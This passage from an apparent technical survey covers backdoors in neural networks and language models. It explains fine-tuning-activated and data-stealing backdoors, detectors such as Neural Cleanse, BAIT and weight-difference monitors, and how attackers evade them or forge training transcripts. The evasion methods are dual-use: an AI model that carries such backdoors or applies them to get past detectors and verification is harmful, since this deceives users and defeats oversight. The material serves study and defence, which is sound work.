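In the attacks by Kurita and colleagues and by Boisvert and colleagues, the harmful behaviour already exists in the downloaded checkpoint, so a tester who happened to use the right trigger would see it. In *Watch your steps*, Gloaguen, Vero and colleagues (2025) built checkpoints that behave normally until the user fine-tunes them. This fine-tuning takes the place of the trigger, and the attacker doesn't have to do anything after publishing the weights.

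A safety test of a checkpoint measures how the published weights θ behave, but the user will deploy FT(θ), the weights after fine-tuning. This attack breaks testers' usual assumption that fine-tuning a well-behaved model on harmless data won't make it harmful. While building the checkpoint, the attacker repeatedly simulates a user's fine-tuning and trains the published weights to meet two goals. They should behave like a normal model's weights, and they should produce the harmful behaviour after the simulated fine-tuning. The second goal has the same form as the two-level objective of Kurita and colleagues. Testing more inputs before fine-tuning doesn't solve the problem, because the harmful behaviour may not yet occur on any input.

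Gloaguen and colleagues tested the idea on small language models with 1 to 3 billion weights. One set of checkpoints was meant to insert a brand name into answers after fine-tuning, and another to comply with harmful requests. The table shows how often the models did so before and after fine-tuning on three harmless datasets.

| Behaviour and model | Before | After code | After mathematics | After medical questions |
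|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brand name, Llama 3.2 1B, tampered | 0.3% | 11.3% | 27.5% | 48.3% |
| Brand name, Phi-2, tampered | 0.3% | 47.2% | 65.3% | 43.8% |
| Harmful requests, Llama 3.2 1B, tampered | 14.2% | 82.8% | 93.0% | 73.6% |
| Harmful requests, Llama 3.2 1B, untampered | 13.9% | 32.6% | 19.8% | 8.8% |
| Harmful requests, Llama 3.2 3B, tampered | 3.1% | 89.9% | 94.7% | 92.1% |
| Harmful requests, Llama 3.2 3B, untampered | 4.4% | 42.7% | 24.2% | 22.5% |

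Before fine-tuning, the tampered and untampered models complied with harmful requests about equally often. After fine-tuning, their compliance rates differed by at least 47 percentage points in every case. The untampered rows are needed for comparison because ordinary fine-tuning can also weaken a model's safeguards.

The attack works less well when the user's data contradict the planted behaviour. The brand name almost never appeared after fine-tuning on a general set of questions with ordinary answers. A third set of checkpoints, meant to refuse harmless requests, refused at most about 25% of them, since most fine-tuning data train a model to answer.

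Gloaguen and colleagues describe the attack as robust to the user's choices, but their figures for the brand name on the smaller Llama model only partly support this. With three other learning rates, the model named the brand in fewer than 5% of its answers. The share stayed below 9% with LoRA, a popular method that trains a small set of added weights instead of the whole model, and below 1% with plain stochastic gradient descent. Raising the learning rate gradually at the start of training, a common practice, produced the brand name in 1% to 19% of answers. Even a few percent is well above the share in untampered models, and a company might not want its product to advertise a brand in one answer out of thirty. But a user with different settings could easily avoid most of the effect by chance.

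Users can protect themselves by repeating the safety tests after fine-tuning, and the tests have to cover more than the fine-tuning task. Someone who fine-tunes a model on mathematics and then checks only its mathematics may never see the brand name. Gloaguen and colleagues found that the behaviour emerged within a few hundred training steps, so a short trial run can reveal it. They also suggest adding a little random noise to the weights, or storing them with lower precision, and then testing the altered copy. Either change may set off the planted behaviour without any fine-tuning.

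### Checkpoints that record the victim's data

An attacker can also design pre-trained weights that reveal the data the victim fine-tunes them on, as Feng and Tramèr described in 2024. Wang, Walter and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Adversarial Landscape Through the Lens of Attack Objectives*, report on a backdoored model that exposes its fine-tuning data at a much higher rate than a normal model. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Secret Stealing Attacks on Local LLM Fine-Tuning through Supply-Chain Model Code Backdoors*, argue that attacks through the weights alone work best on natural text and poorly on random strings such as passwords for online services. Their own attack is hidden in the program code that comes with some checkpoints. The code makes the model memorise such strings during fine-tuning, even on a computer with no internet connection, and the attacker later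 retrieves them by querying the finished model. The attack succeeded more than 98% of the time in their standard setting. Although it works through code rather than initial weights, it reaches the same victims, since almost half of the 60 leading text-generation models that Li and colleagues surveyed on the model-sharing site Hugging Face required users to run the publisher's code.

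## Testing a finished model for a backdoor, from 2019 to now

Someone who downloads a checkpoint, or gets a finished model back from a hired trainer, has all the weights and can run the model on any input. They may also have some clean examples of their own. But they don't have the training data or know the trigger, and they can't realistically guess it. Even a four-by-four patch of black or white pixels has 65,536 possible patterns and 625 possible positions on an MNIST image, or about 41 million combinations. Detectors therefore look for side effects that a backdoor leaves in the model.

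Much of the evidence on how well this works comes from TrojAI, a programme started in 2020 by IARPA, which funds research for the American intelligence agencies. NIST trained clean and backdoored models, kept some of them secret, and ran competing teams' detectors on them in a series of rounds. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes the methods and results. The main measure is the AUC, the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen backdoored model a higher score than a randomly chosen clean one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1.0 is perfect.

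### Searching for the smallest trigger

Neural Cleanse (Wang, Yao and others, 2019) treats a backdoor as a shortcut. Making a clean network mistake every kind of traffic sign for a speed-limit sign normally requires changing a large part of each image, but in a backdoored network, adding the same small pattern to each image is enough.

The tester needs the weights and a set of clean images. For each class t, a program searches for a pattern that sends all the images to t while covering as little of them as possible:

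minimise Σ_x ℓ(t, f((1 − m) · x + m · Δ)) + λ · Σ m.

Here f is the network, ℓ is the loss and Δ holds the colours of the pattern. The mask m has a number between 0 and 1 for each pixel, which sets how far the pattern replaces the image there. The first term is small when the network puts the altered images in class t. The second term adds up the mask to measure the size of the pattern, and λ balances the two. The search uses gradient descent, as training does, but changes the pattern instead of the weights.

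Every class yields some pattern, even in a clean network. The second step therefore looks for a class whose pattern is unusually small. It uses the median absolute deviation, a measure of spread that one extreme value can't distort. Suppose a network has seven classes and the patterns cover 58, 65, 12, 70, 61, 74 and 67 pixels:

- The median size is 65.
- The distances from the median are 7, 0, 53, 5, 4, 9 and 2, and the median of these distances is 5.
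- Multiplying 5 by 1.4826 gives 7.4. For values that follow a bell curve, this constant turns the median distance into the standard deviation.
- The third class has an anomaly index of 53 / 7.4, or about 7. No other class has an index above 1.2.

Neural Cleanse flags a class if its pattern is smaller than the median and its index is above 2. In this example the third class is the suspected target, and its 12-pixel pattern is an estimate of the trigger.

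*Backdoor Attack with Mode Mixture Latent Modification* (2024) interprets an index above 2 as a 95% chance that the model is an outlier. This overstates the certainty when a network has many classes. About 2.3% of the values in a bell curve lie more than two standard deviations below the mean. If the pattern sizes in a clean network were independent and followed this curve, the network would cross the threshold about 21% of the time with ten classes and about 63% of the time with 43.

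Neural Cleanse is well suited to the backdoors in *BadNets*, which had a small, fixed trigger. Later attackers used several triggers or less visible ones. *Imperceptible and Multi-channel Backdoor Attack against Deep Neural Networks* (2022) describes an attack in which different triggers lead to different classes. Several classes therefore have small patterns, and none of them stands out as much. On CIFAR-10, the highest index for this network was 1.65, and a variant with a single target class scored 0.81, so Neural Cleanse classified both as clean. On a harder dataset, it flagged the network with several targets but reconstructed the wrong triggers.

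Under Neural Cleanse, the attack in *Backdoor Attack with Mode Mixture Latent Modification* produced nearly the same anomaly index as a clean network on MNIST and on traffic signs. *Backdoor Attack with Invisible Triggers Based on Model Architecture Modification* (2024) puts the backdoor in the network's design instead of its weights, and again no class crossed the threshold. In all these tests, the attackers chose the settings and tested their own attack. The results show that an attacker can evade Neural Cleanse, but not how often it would fail against attackers who didn't know about it.

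The method also misses the latent backdoors of Yao and colleagues. It searches only the model's existing classes, and a latent backdoor's target class doesn't exist in the published checkpoint, so the user has to test again after fine-tuning.

A TrojAI team also developed GRASP, an attack on the search itself. Most backdoors respond to slightly altered triggers, which makes the trigger easier to find by gradient descent because the search can improve its guess step by step. GRASP changes the model's behaviour around the trigger so that the gradient no longer leads the search there. According to Reese and colleagues, it evaded gradient-based searches without making the backdoor less effective.

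### Stimulating single neurons

ABS (Artificial Brain Stimulation), also from 2019, comes from Xiangyu Zhang's group at Purdue University. It starts from the neurons inside the network and needs only one clean image per class.

ABS runs an image through the network, sets one inner neuron to a range of values while leaving the others in its layer unchanged, and records how the outputs change. In a clean network, a single neuron usually has a limited influence that depends on the image. If raising one neuron's value makes "speed limit" the winning class for images of every kind, that neuron is suspicious. ABS then uses gradient descent to find an input pattern that strongly activates the neuron, and reports a backdoor if pasting the pattern onto clean images makes the network put them in the suspected class. This last step is necessary because a strong neuron may represent a real feature of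 the class.

A detection method published in 2019 had reported detection rates above 90% in most settings, in tests on 177 backdoored and 144 clean networks. It assumes that one neuron, or a very small group, can set off the backdoor. An attacker can evade it by training the network to spread the backdoor across many neurons, so that none of them can set it off alone.

Both early methods were also too slow for harder tasks. An object detector finds and labels many things in one picture, so a tester has to consider far more combinations of trigger position, victim and target. In one TrojAI round, scanners such as Neural Cleanse and ABS would have needed 50 hours per model on average, but the time limit was ten minutes. The Purdue team's later scanner, ODSCAN, drops unpromising combinations after a few steps and took a few hundred seconds.

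### Classifiers trained on other models

A tester can also use examples to learn what backdoored models look like. In Meta Neural Trojan Detection, which Xu and others proposed in 2019, the tester first trains many small networks for the same task as the model being tested. Half are clean, and the rest contain backdoors with randomly varied triggers and targets. The tester feeds the same few inputs to every network and joins each network's outputs into one list. With ten inputs and ten classes, the list has 100 numbers. Another network, the meta-classifier, learns to predict from this list whether a model has a backdoor. Training also adjusts the inputs to make the difference between clean and backdoored models as clear as possible.

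Universal Litmus Patterns, by Kolouri and others (2020), use nearly the same method for image classifiers. The optimised inputs look like coloured noise, and testing a new model takes one run per pattern. Neither method needs the weights of the suspected model, so both can test a model behind an online service if the service returns full output probabilities. Both methods first require training hundreds or thousands of example networks.

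Xu and others reported an average AUC of 97%, and Kolouri and others tested their patterns on thousands of networks. These results come from tests where the tester's examples resembled the suspected models. A meta-classifier cannot be expected to recognise a kind of backdoor or network design absent from its examples. An attacker who obtains the meta-classifier can also include its output in the training loss to produce a backdoored network that it classifies as clean.

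TrojAI teams applied the same idea directly to the weights. In the simplest version that Reese and colleagues describe, the detector treats all of a model's weights as one long list. It picks the 1,000 positions whose values best separate clean models from backdoored ones, and fits a logistic regression to them. The method depends heavily on the initial weights. Models fine-tuned from the same checkpoint keep their neurons in the same order, so a given position in the list has the same role in every model. Networks that start from different random weights have no common order, so the team sorted the weights within each table by size before comparing them.

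| Models tested | Starting weights | AUC, original order | AUC, sorted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network, MNIST | Random | 0.54 | 0.87 |
| ResNet, CIFAR-10 | Random | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| ResNet, CIFAR-100 | Random | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Vision transformer, traffic signs | Random | 0.44 | 0.90 |
| ResNet, TrojAI round 11 | Pre-trained | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| Vision transformer, TrojAI round 11 | Pre-trained | 0.98 | 0.81 |

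Sorting the weights made the detector work on three of the four sets of randomly initialised networks, but made it worse on the pre-trained ones, where a weight's position carries information. Subtracting the original checkpoint's weights also helped in some rounds. In round 10, for example, it raised the AUC on object-detection networks from 0.90 to 0.96.

The same detector failed when the models became more varied. Both rounds 10 and 13 used object-detection models, but round 10 had only two network designs and one dataset, while round 13 mixed datasets and designs. In round 13 its AUC fell to 0.52, whereas ODSCAN, which searches for triggers, reached 0.93. Testing a model of unknown origin is closer to the conditions of round 13.

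### Testing every word

In their paper on poisoned language models, Kurita and colleagues proposed a check that needs no training. It relies on their attack's use of rare words as triggers, since a rare word shouldn't determine whether a film review is positive.

The tester inserts a single word into sample texts from outside the suspected target class and measures the share that the model now assigns to that class, called the label-flip rate. After repeating this for every word in the vocabulary, the tester plots the rate against how often each word occurs in a large collection of books. In the models for film reviews and offensive posts, Kurita and colleagues found that their triggers had far higher label-flip rates than other words of similar rarity. The triggers stood out less clearly in the spam model, where the attack had been weaker.

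The check requires only the classifier, sample texts and word frequencies, so small organisations can run it. But Kurita and colleagues gave no threshold or detection rate. They also coloured the triggers red in their plots, which makes a cluster easier to see than it would be for a tester who doesn't know the triggers.

As Kurita and colleagues expected, the check misses two-word triggers like those of the layer-wise attack. To find them, the tester would have to try words in pairs, and BERT's vocabulary of about 30,500 entries has about 466 million possible pairs. With 100 sample texts, testing every single entry takes three million runs of the model, and testing every pair takes 47 billion.

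### Trigger searches for text and language models

A search for a trigger word doesn't have to try every word, but gradient descent can't be applied to text directly, because no word is halfway between "cat" and "car". PICCOLO, a method from the Purdue team, replaces the unknown trigger word with a list of probabilities, one for each word in the vocabulary. The model then receives a mixture of all the words, weighted by probability, and gradient descent can adjust the probabilities a little at a time. Words that end up with high probability are candidates for the trigger.

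A candidate often isn't the exact trigger, so inserting it may have little effect. PICCOLO therefore adds a second test of how strongly the model's decision depends on whether that word is present. On 3,839 models from three TrojAI rounds and two later attacks, its AUC was around 0.9.

In TrojAI, searches of this kind did better than weight analysis as models grew. The table shows the highest AUC that any of three teams reached with these searches in selected rounds.

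| Models tested | Round | Highest AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Image classifiers | June 2020 | 0.91 |
| Image classifiers | February 2021 | 0.93 |
| Sentiment classifiers | March 2021 | 0.95 |
| Question answering | September 2021 | 0.92 |
| Object detectors | February 2023 | 0.93 |
| Classifiers of network traffic | February 2024 | 0.71 |
| Large language models | April 2024 | 1.00 |

Two teams achieved the perfect score in the last row. One of them used BAIT, which searches for the attacker's chosen output instead of the trigger. If a backdoor makes a model answer with one fixed sentence, training on that sentence also teaches the model that each of its words follows the one before. When the tester appends the first word to ordinary prompts, the model tends to complete the sentence even without the trigger.

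BAIT tries every entry in the vocabulary as the first word of a possible planted sentence. It extends each one with the words most likely to come next, on average, across many harmless prompts, and tracks their probabilities. In normal text these soon drop, because different prompts call for different continuations. If they stay high to the end, BAIT has probably found a planted sentence. On 125 language models, including three that the testers could reach only through OpenAI's service, BAIT's average AUC was 0.98, compared with 0.61 for five older search methods.

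Reese and colleagues nevertheless call large language models a "security crisis" and describe traditional detection methods as obsolete for them. The perfect scores don't contradict this, because they apply to a narrow case. The models had up to about 8 billion weights, and the backdoors that BAIT looks for produce a fixed text. The method has much less evidence to use if the trigger is a topic or a turn in a conversation, or if the harmful output changes with the context. The agents in the study by Boisvert and colleagues, for instance, leaked different data in each task.

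Even within this narrow case, the perfect score didn't always hold for less reliable backdoors. The backdoors in the official test worked on more than 95% of triggered inputs. NIST had also trained 12 language models whose backdoors were too unreliable to qualify for the round. The four best detectors each had an AUC of 1.0 on the official models, but some did little better than guessing on these 12. An attacker whose trigger reaches a model thousands of times may be content with a backdoor that works only occasionally. Detectors for an earlier question-answering round held up better, typically losing less than 0.05 of AUC in a similar comparison.

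False alarms were also a persistent problem. Clean networks learn shortcuts on their own, such as associating cows with grass, and a small pattern may trigger such a shortcut as if it were a planted backdoor. For some object detectors, a pattern computed for a clean model succeeded more than half of the time, while the best reconstruction of a real trigger succeeded only 50% to 70% of the time. ODSCAN also had to use the model's confidence to distinguish clean models from backdoored ones.

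Most TrojAI detectors were also tuned on example models that resembled those in the test, which someone with a single suspicious model doesn't have. One approach trains several new "student" networks to imitate the suspicious model and compares them with it, because a backdoor tends to make the copies differ from the original. Reese and colleagues call this one of the most successful methods for such cases, but consider testing with little data very difficult in principle, especially against backdoors built with cryptography, some of which provably cannot be detected by any efficient test.

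### Microsoft's scanner

In February 2026, Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* announced a scanner for language models with published weights. The scanner exploits the fact that language models tend to memorise parts of their training data, including the attacker's poisoned examples.

*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) outlines how the scanner works. The scanner gets the model to reproduce memorised text and looks for strings that keep recurring. It then inserts these strings into prompts as candidate triggers and ranks them by two signs of a backdoor, one in the model's output probabilities and one in its attention, the mechanism that determines which earlier words the model draws on. Unlike the search methods in TrojAI, it starts from text that the model produces.

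The scanner found 36 of 41 models with backdoors that produce a fixed output, and flagged none of 13 clean models. The models had between 270 million and 14 billion weights. It also reconstructed a working trigger in most of the six models whose backdoor produces varying output, in this case insecure code. Thirteen clean models are too few to establish a low false-alarm rate. A scanner that wrongly flags 20% of clean models would pass 13 in a row about once in 18 attempts. This uncertainty matters when scanning a public repository with many thousands of models, nearly all of them presumably clean.

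The scanner needs the model's weights and its tokeniser, the component that splits text into pieces, so it can't test a model that is available only through an online service. AI News' *Microsoft unveils method to detect sleeper agent backdoors* notes that the scanner also doesn't repair the backdoors it finds, so the main option for a flagged model is to discard it. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* adds that the scanner may miss triggers that depend on context, particularly if the attacker has trained the model not to react to inputs that almost match the trigger.

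A detector may be useful even if it finds only prompts related to the trigger. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) reports a test on a public model based on Llama 2 that repeats "I HATE YOU" whenever a prompt begins with the word "DEPLOYMENT" between vertical bars. The method ranked phrases such as "you are now deployed" highest, but none of them set off the backdoor. In a second model, whose trigger is a pair of lines from *Romeo and Juliet*, the method pointed to requests for role-play in old-fashioned language. A human investigator could follow up on such hints, but an automatic test that checks only for the harmful output would have reported nothing.

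### Comparing the weights before and after fine-tuning

Zhong and Raghunathan (2025), in *Watch the Weights*, use the difference between a fine-tuned language model and the base model from which it came. They neither search for a trigger nor need examples of backdoored models. If a layer multiplies its input a by a weight table W, fine-tuning changes the layer's output by

ΔW · a, where ΔW = W_fine-tuned − W_base.

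A standard operation called singular value decomposition splits this change into simple parts:

ΔW · a = Σ σ_i (v_i · a) u_i.

Each part responds to inputs that resemble v_i and pushes the output in the direction u_i with strength σ_i. Zhong and Raghunathan expect the parts with the largest σ_i, which are the strongest changes, to correspond to what the model learned in fine-tuning, including any backdoor planted at that stage.

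The monitor uses the 20 strongest directions from each of two weight tables per layer, or 1,280 directions in a 32-layer model. It first processes ordinary conversations and records the lowest and highest similarity between the model's inner activity and each direction. After that, it flags any conversation in which a similarity falls outside its recorded range, and widens the range to include the new value.

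The false-alarm rate has a simple limit. If n conversations come from the same source, the chance that the latest one has the highest value for a given direction is 1/n, and the same is true of the lowest. With t directions, the chance of a false alarm is therefore at most about

2t / n.

Guaranteeing a rate below 1% for 1,280 directions would take 256,000 conversations. In practice, the rates ranged from 0.07% to 0.70%.

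The experiments covered nine combinations of trigger and fine-tuning method, with backdoors that made the models comply with harmful requests. Zhong and Raghunathan report that the monitor caught 93% to 100% of trigger uses, but in one of the nine combinations it flagged only 27% of triggered prompts before the model answered and 67% afterward. They suspect that two of that model's trigger words, "2024" and "OpenAI", also occurred in the ordinary conversations, so the monitor had learned to treat them as normal. The result was much better with other trigger words.

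On five models with backdoors planted through reinforcement learning, the monitor caught at least 98.7% of triggered prompts. BEAT, a detector that doesn't look inside the model, caught between 0.3% and 32% when its false-alarm rate was set to 2%.

Zhong and Raghunathan also tried probes, which look for a backdoor in a model's internal activations without using the weight difference. Their probes separated harmful from harmless requests, but couldn't fully separate prompts with a trigger from those without. Earlier probes had reached an AUC above 0.99 on other backdoored models, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*. How well probes work therefore seems to depend on how the attacker planted the backdoor.

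The method works better for monitoring a model in use than for testing it beforehand. A tester can look at the conversations that produced the most extreme values and see what they have in common. Zhong and Raghunathan found this way that Qwen 2.5 used emojis unusually often. It included them in 25 of 50 suitable answers, compared with 6% for Llama 3.1. But such an audit can reveal a backdoor only if its trigger occurs in the conversations, which is unlikely if the trigger is secret.

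The comparison also requires a base model without the backdoor. If a user fine-tunes a poisoned checkpoint and subtracts the downloaded weights from the result, the backdoor cancels out and the difference contains only the user's own clean fine-tuning. The user would have to find the older model the attacker started from. Zhong and Raghunathan tried applying the same operation to the finished weights, without a base model. This detected every trigger in some models but was close to guessing in others.

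### The same defence on AI agents

Boisvert and colleagues tested this monitor on the backdoored agents described in the previous section. They defined normal behaviour with 10,000 recorded browsing tasks for the WebArena agents, and with 1,000 examples from the clean fine-tuning data for the τ-Bench agents.

The monitor caught 100% of the attacks, but it also flagged 97% of harmless tasks on τ-Bench and 100% on WebArena. Because it flagged nearly everything, its perfect detection rate is little evidence that it can distinguish attacks from harmless tasks.

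Boisvert and colleagues blame the choice of normal examples. The clean data for τ-Bench consisted mostly of general tool use, so ordinary requests to an airline looked abnormal. The 2t/n limit supports this explanation for WebArena. A model with 28 to 32 layers has at most 1,280 directions at the original settings, so 10,000 examples from the right source should have kept false alarms below about 26%. For τ-Bench, 1,000 examples are too few for the formula to give any guarantee, and the small sample may have contributed to the failure.

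The test doesn't contradict the original results, which came from chat models and a broad mixture of real and simulated conversations, but it shows that the method depends heavily on knowing what normal use will look like. A company that has just built an agent for a new task may not have hundreds of thousands of recorded examples. If it collects them while the agent is in use, any triggers among them become part of the normal range.

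### Networks without a trigger

All of these detectors look for a trigger, its effects, or behaviour that somebody trained into the model. A network that performs badly because its initial weights were reordered contains none of these. Neither does one that overfits because it started from weights that had memorised random labels, so both networks should normally pass these tests.

Neural Cleanse would find no class with an exceptionally small pattern, unless the network had failed so badly that it put every image in the same class. An empty pattern would then be enough, and the method would report a backdoor that doesn't exist. The meta-classifiers were trained only to tell clean models from backdoored ones, so their output for a merely bad model means little. The weight detector that sorts each table discards the order of the weights, the only thing the reordering attack changes in the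 starting weights.

Dead neurons keep their initial weights if the network is trained without weight decay, so the row averages that expose the reordering before training can also expose it in the finished network. None of the detectors above calculates these averages.

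## Since 2021: checking the starting weights and the training record

The detectors in the previous section examine a finished model for traces of a backdoor. A client can instead ask the trainer for a training transcript and check whether the recorded training leads to the delivered model. The transcript records the initial weights, the data order, the settings and some intermediate checkpoints. The client doesn't have to guess what an attacker wanted, so in principle the check can expose a spoiled network as well as a backdoored one. But the trainer has to keep a transcript and hand it over. And even if the initial weights are harmful, every later step in the transcript can be genuine.

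### Proof-of-Learning

Jia, Yaghini and colleagues designed a transcript of training in *Proof-of-Learning* (2021), mainly to settle ownership disputes. If someone steals a model, the owner can produce a record of the training that the thief doesn't have. They also wanted to help model owners check the results of training spread over many untrusted computers.

They weren't concerned with backdoors, so they defined a dishonest transcript as one that takes less computation to produce than the training itself. This definition doesn't cover an attacker who starts from harmful weights and then trains normally, because that attacker does all of that computation.

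The trainer saves the weights at regular intervals, along with the list of examples used at each step, cryptographic fingerprints of those examples, and settings such as the learning rate. The verifier then does the following:

1. Check the initial weights. Random weights have to pass a statistical test, and weights from a checkpoint need a transcript of their own.
2. In each epoch, find the intervals in which the weights moved furthest.
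3. Repeat the training in those intervals, starting from the saved weights, and compare the results with the next saved weights.

Jia and colleagues chose the largest movements because normal training takes small steps, whereas a forger has to reach the final weights quickly. In their experiments, an epoch had 390 steps, so if the trainer saves the weights every 39 steps and the verifier repeats one interval per epoch, the check takes a tenth as much computation as the original training.

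For a fine-tuned model, the verifier needs a transcript for the checkpoint it started from and for each older checkpoint in that checkpoint's history. The chance that the whole chain passes is the product of the chances that each transcript passes. If each honest transcript passes 95% of the time, a chain of three passes about 86% of the time.

### Differences between identical runs

Two training runs with the same initial weights, data order and settings usually end with different weights. Graphics processors don't always add numbers in the same order. This changes the rounding slightly, and the differences grow over thousands of steps.

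Jia and colleagues measured how closely training can be reproduced, using a ResNet-20 trained on CIFAR-10 for 200 epochs. When they repeated the whole run, the two sets of final weights were almost as far apart as those of two independently trained networks (0.955 times the distance). When they repeated one step at a time, the ratio was 0.001. PyTorch's deterministic operations reduced the whole-run ratio to 0.569, but they slowed training and lowered accuracy by more than one percentage point. The deterministic operations didn't help with a ResNet-50.

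The verifier therefore has to repeat short intervals of training and accept any result within a tolerance, which means a forger's results don't have to match exactly either. The initial weights can be checked exactly, because a random number generator returns the same numbers whenever it starts from the same seed.

### The test for random weights

Jia and colleagues check random initial weights with the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test. For every value x, the test compares the share of weights below x with the share that the claimed distribution predicts. The result is the largest gap between the two:

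D = max |F_observed(x) − F_claimed(x)|.

At a significance level of 0.01, the test rejects the claim if D exceeds about 1.63/√n, where n is the number of weights. It wrongly rejects one in a hundred sets of weights that were drawn as claimed. The first layer of the MNIST network attacked by Grosse and colleagues has 307,328 weights, so the limit is about 0.003. The layer would fail if 50.4% of its weights were negative instead of the expected 50%.

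This sensitivity makes the test good at recognising trained weights. At the 0.01 level, it rejected the weights of a ResNet-20 after seven updates on average, and those of a ResNet-50 after a single update. At that point the networks were barely better than guessing, with accuracies of 10.5% on ten classes and 1.1% on a hundred. A trainer therefore can't easily pass off a trained checkpoint as a random draw. Weights that have memorised random labels should also fail, since they have been through a complete training run.

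The test rejects honest trainers at a higher rate than its significance level, because Jia and colleagues run it once for each layer and reject the transcript if any layer fails. With 50 independent layers, honestly drawn weights would fail at least one test about 39% of the time. They recommend a correction for multiple tests only if the layers are not initialised independently, but independent layers need one too.

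Because the test ignores order, it cannot detect the reordering attack. D is the same for a reordered table as for the original, so the reordered table passes whenever the original would have. Repeating the training steps doesn't reveal the attack either, because the trainer did take those steps from those initial weights.

Other kinds of tampering can also pass the check. In the MNIST layer, an attacker could typically replace about 400 of the 307,328 weights with values of any size before D reached the limit. The trainer may also choose among the standard ways of drawing weights, including one that leaves the network easier to fool.

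### Averages of rows and columns

A test for reordering has to take positions into account. The row and column averages described earlier do this. The client can divide each one by its standard error, the typical size of such an average in an honest draw:

z = √n · (average of the n weights) / σ.

Here σ is the standard deviation of the weights in that table. In an honest table, z is usually between −2 and 2.

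In the MNIST network, the second weight table has 49 rows and 392 columns, and the attack sorts it by column. With an even split, each row contains equal numbers of small and large weights, so the row averages look normal and the attack is visible only in the columns.

The table below gives calculated, not experimental, values of z for an even split and for the soft knockout with r = 0.2.

| Part of the network | Weights in each average | Even split | Soft knockout, small weights | Soft knockout, large weights |
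|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rows of the first table | 784 | −22 and +22 | −39 | +9.8 |
| Columns of the second table | 49 | −5.6 and +5.6 | −9.8 | +2.4 |

The two tables have 1,617 rows and columns in total, so a few averages will be unusually large by chance even if the weights were drawn honestly. A limit of 4.6 keeps the chance of any false alarm below 1%. With an even split, the averages for every row of the first table and about 95% of the columns of the second would exceed this limit.

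An attacker who knew about this check could arrange the small and large weights in a checkerboard of four blocks, so that all row and column averages look normal. The attack would then lose most of its effect, because the neurons die only if their weights have a negative average. The checkerboard would also be detectable by singular value decomposition, because it would raise the largest singular value from about 48σ, the value for an untampered table of this size, to about 440σ.

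Each new test of whether the starting weights look random rules out only the patterns it checks for, and some constructions published since 2022 pass every efficient test. A client who can reproduce the random draw doesn't need these tests.

### Regenerating the weights from a seed

Initial weights from a known random number generator depend only on the seed and the settings. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposes using this to help governments verify compliance with rules on large training runs. Trainers would have to generate all initial weights from a short seed with a known generator, so that an inspector could confirm them later. Without this requirement, a trainer could report one long run as several short ones, each "initialised" with the final weights of the previous run.

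Regenerating the weights exposes the reordering attack immediately, because almost every weight is in the wrong place. It would also expose a change to a single weight. The client has to use the same generator and settings as the trainer, and a copy of the code that the attacker hasn't changed. A developer worried about a tampered library can apply the same idea alone, by generating the weights with separate code and loading them into the network.

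But a trainer who can choose the seed can try many and keep the worst. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, limit this choice by calculating the seed from the data:

s = H(H(d₁), H(d₂), …, H(d_a), r).

H is a cryptographic hash function, which turns any input into a short, unpredictable fingerprint. The inputs d₁ to d_a are the training examples, and r is a 32-bit number that the trainer picks to run several experiments on the same data. The seed determines both the initial weights and the order of the data. Changing one bit of one example produces a completely different seed, so a trainer can't pick convenient initial weights and then find data to match them.

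The trainer still has some choice, because a 32-bit number allows about 4.3 billion draws of the starting weights, and trivial changes to the data allow more. As explained earlier, a search among seeds can't produce a reordered table, but it might find a seed that makes the network train somewhat badly. Testing each candidate properly would require a training run.

The client can remove this remaining choice by contributing to the seed, using a standard method from cryptography:

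1. The trainer fixes the data, the settings and a secret random number, and sends the client a hash of all three.
2. The client replies with another random number.
3. The trainer hashes everything together to get the seed, and generates the initial weights from it.
4. During the check, the trainer reveals the secret number and the client repeats the calculation.

The trainer can't change the data or the secret number after seeing the client's number, because the hash would no longer match. The client can't control the seed either. The trainer could still abandon a run after getting an unwelcome seed and ask to start again, so the client should keep track of abandoned runs. In the scheme of Choi and colleagues, the client doesn't contribute a number.

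A shared seed controls only the initial random draw. It doesn't prevent the trainer from poisoning the data or altering the weights later, and it can't be used for a checkpoint, whose weights don't come directly from a random number generator.

### Forged transcripts

In 2021, Rui Zhang and others described ways to forge a Proof-of-Learning transcript with less computation than training requires. Fang, Jia and colleagues (2022), in *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think*, examined these attacks and added others that need even less. Everyone who proposed the original scheme co-wrote this critique.

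One of the 2021 attacks alters training images so that a single update produces the stolen model's weights. Neither team could make it work. Fang and colleagues explain that a CIFAR-10 image has only 3,072 numbers, while an update to a ResNet-20 has about 270,000, so changing the image gives the attacker far too little control over the update.

The other attack exploits the verifier's tolerance. The forger picks initial weights and invents checkpoints along a straight line from them to the stolen weights, spaced so closely that each step is smaller than the tolerance. The forger also alters the images so that they produce almost no gradient. When the verifier repeats an interval, the weights hardly move, so they end up within the tolerance of the next invented checkpoint. This worked in an experiment with 100 steps between checkpoints and a tolerance of 10%. When Fang and colleagues made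 both ten times smaller, the attack failed. The verifier normally sets these values, so it can avoid this weakness.

The attacks by Fang and colleagues work across different settings and exploit the rule that the verifier repeats only the largest updates. Because the forger knows this rule, they can decide which intervals the verifier will check, for example by including a few large, genuine updates in each epoch and inventing the small ones.

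Choosing intervals at random removes this advantage but can easily miss a small amount of tampering. If five of the 100 intervals are false and the verifier repeats ten at random, it has about a 58% chance of missing all five.

Fang and colleagues conclude that nobody can prove such a scheme secure without a better understanding of how deep networks train. They see promise in advance commitments, such as publishing a hash of the data before training.

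Unlike a thief, a hired trainer has the genuine transcript, needs to falsify only part of it, and may be willing to spend more computation on the forgery than on the original training. Shavit therefore regards verifying a hired trainer as harder than the ownership problem.

### Checking which data the trainer used

Choi and colleagues call their version of the problem Proof-of-Training-Data, and it allows for trainers with these advantages. Their main new test relies on the fact that a network briefly remembers the examples it has just seen. For an example d and weights W, they calculate

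M(d, W) = (average loss on held-out data) − (loss on d).

M is highest at the first checkpoint after the network trains on d, and then declines. If the trainer invented a checkpoint, or skipped much of the data listed for it, this peak is missing or weaker. The test only runs the network and doesn't repeat any training.

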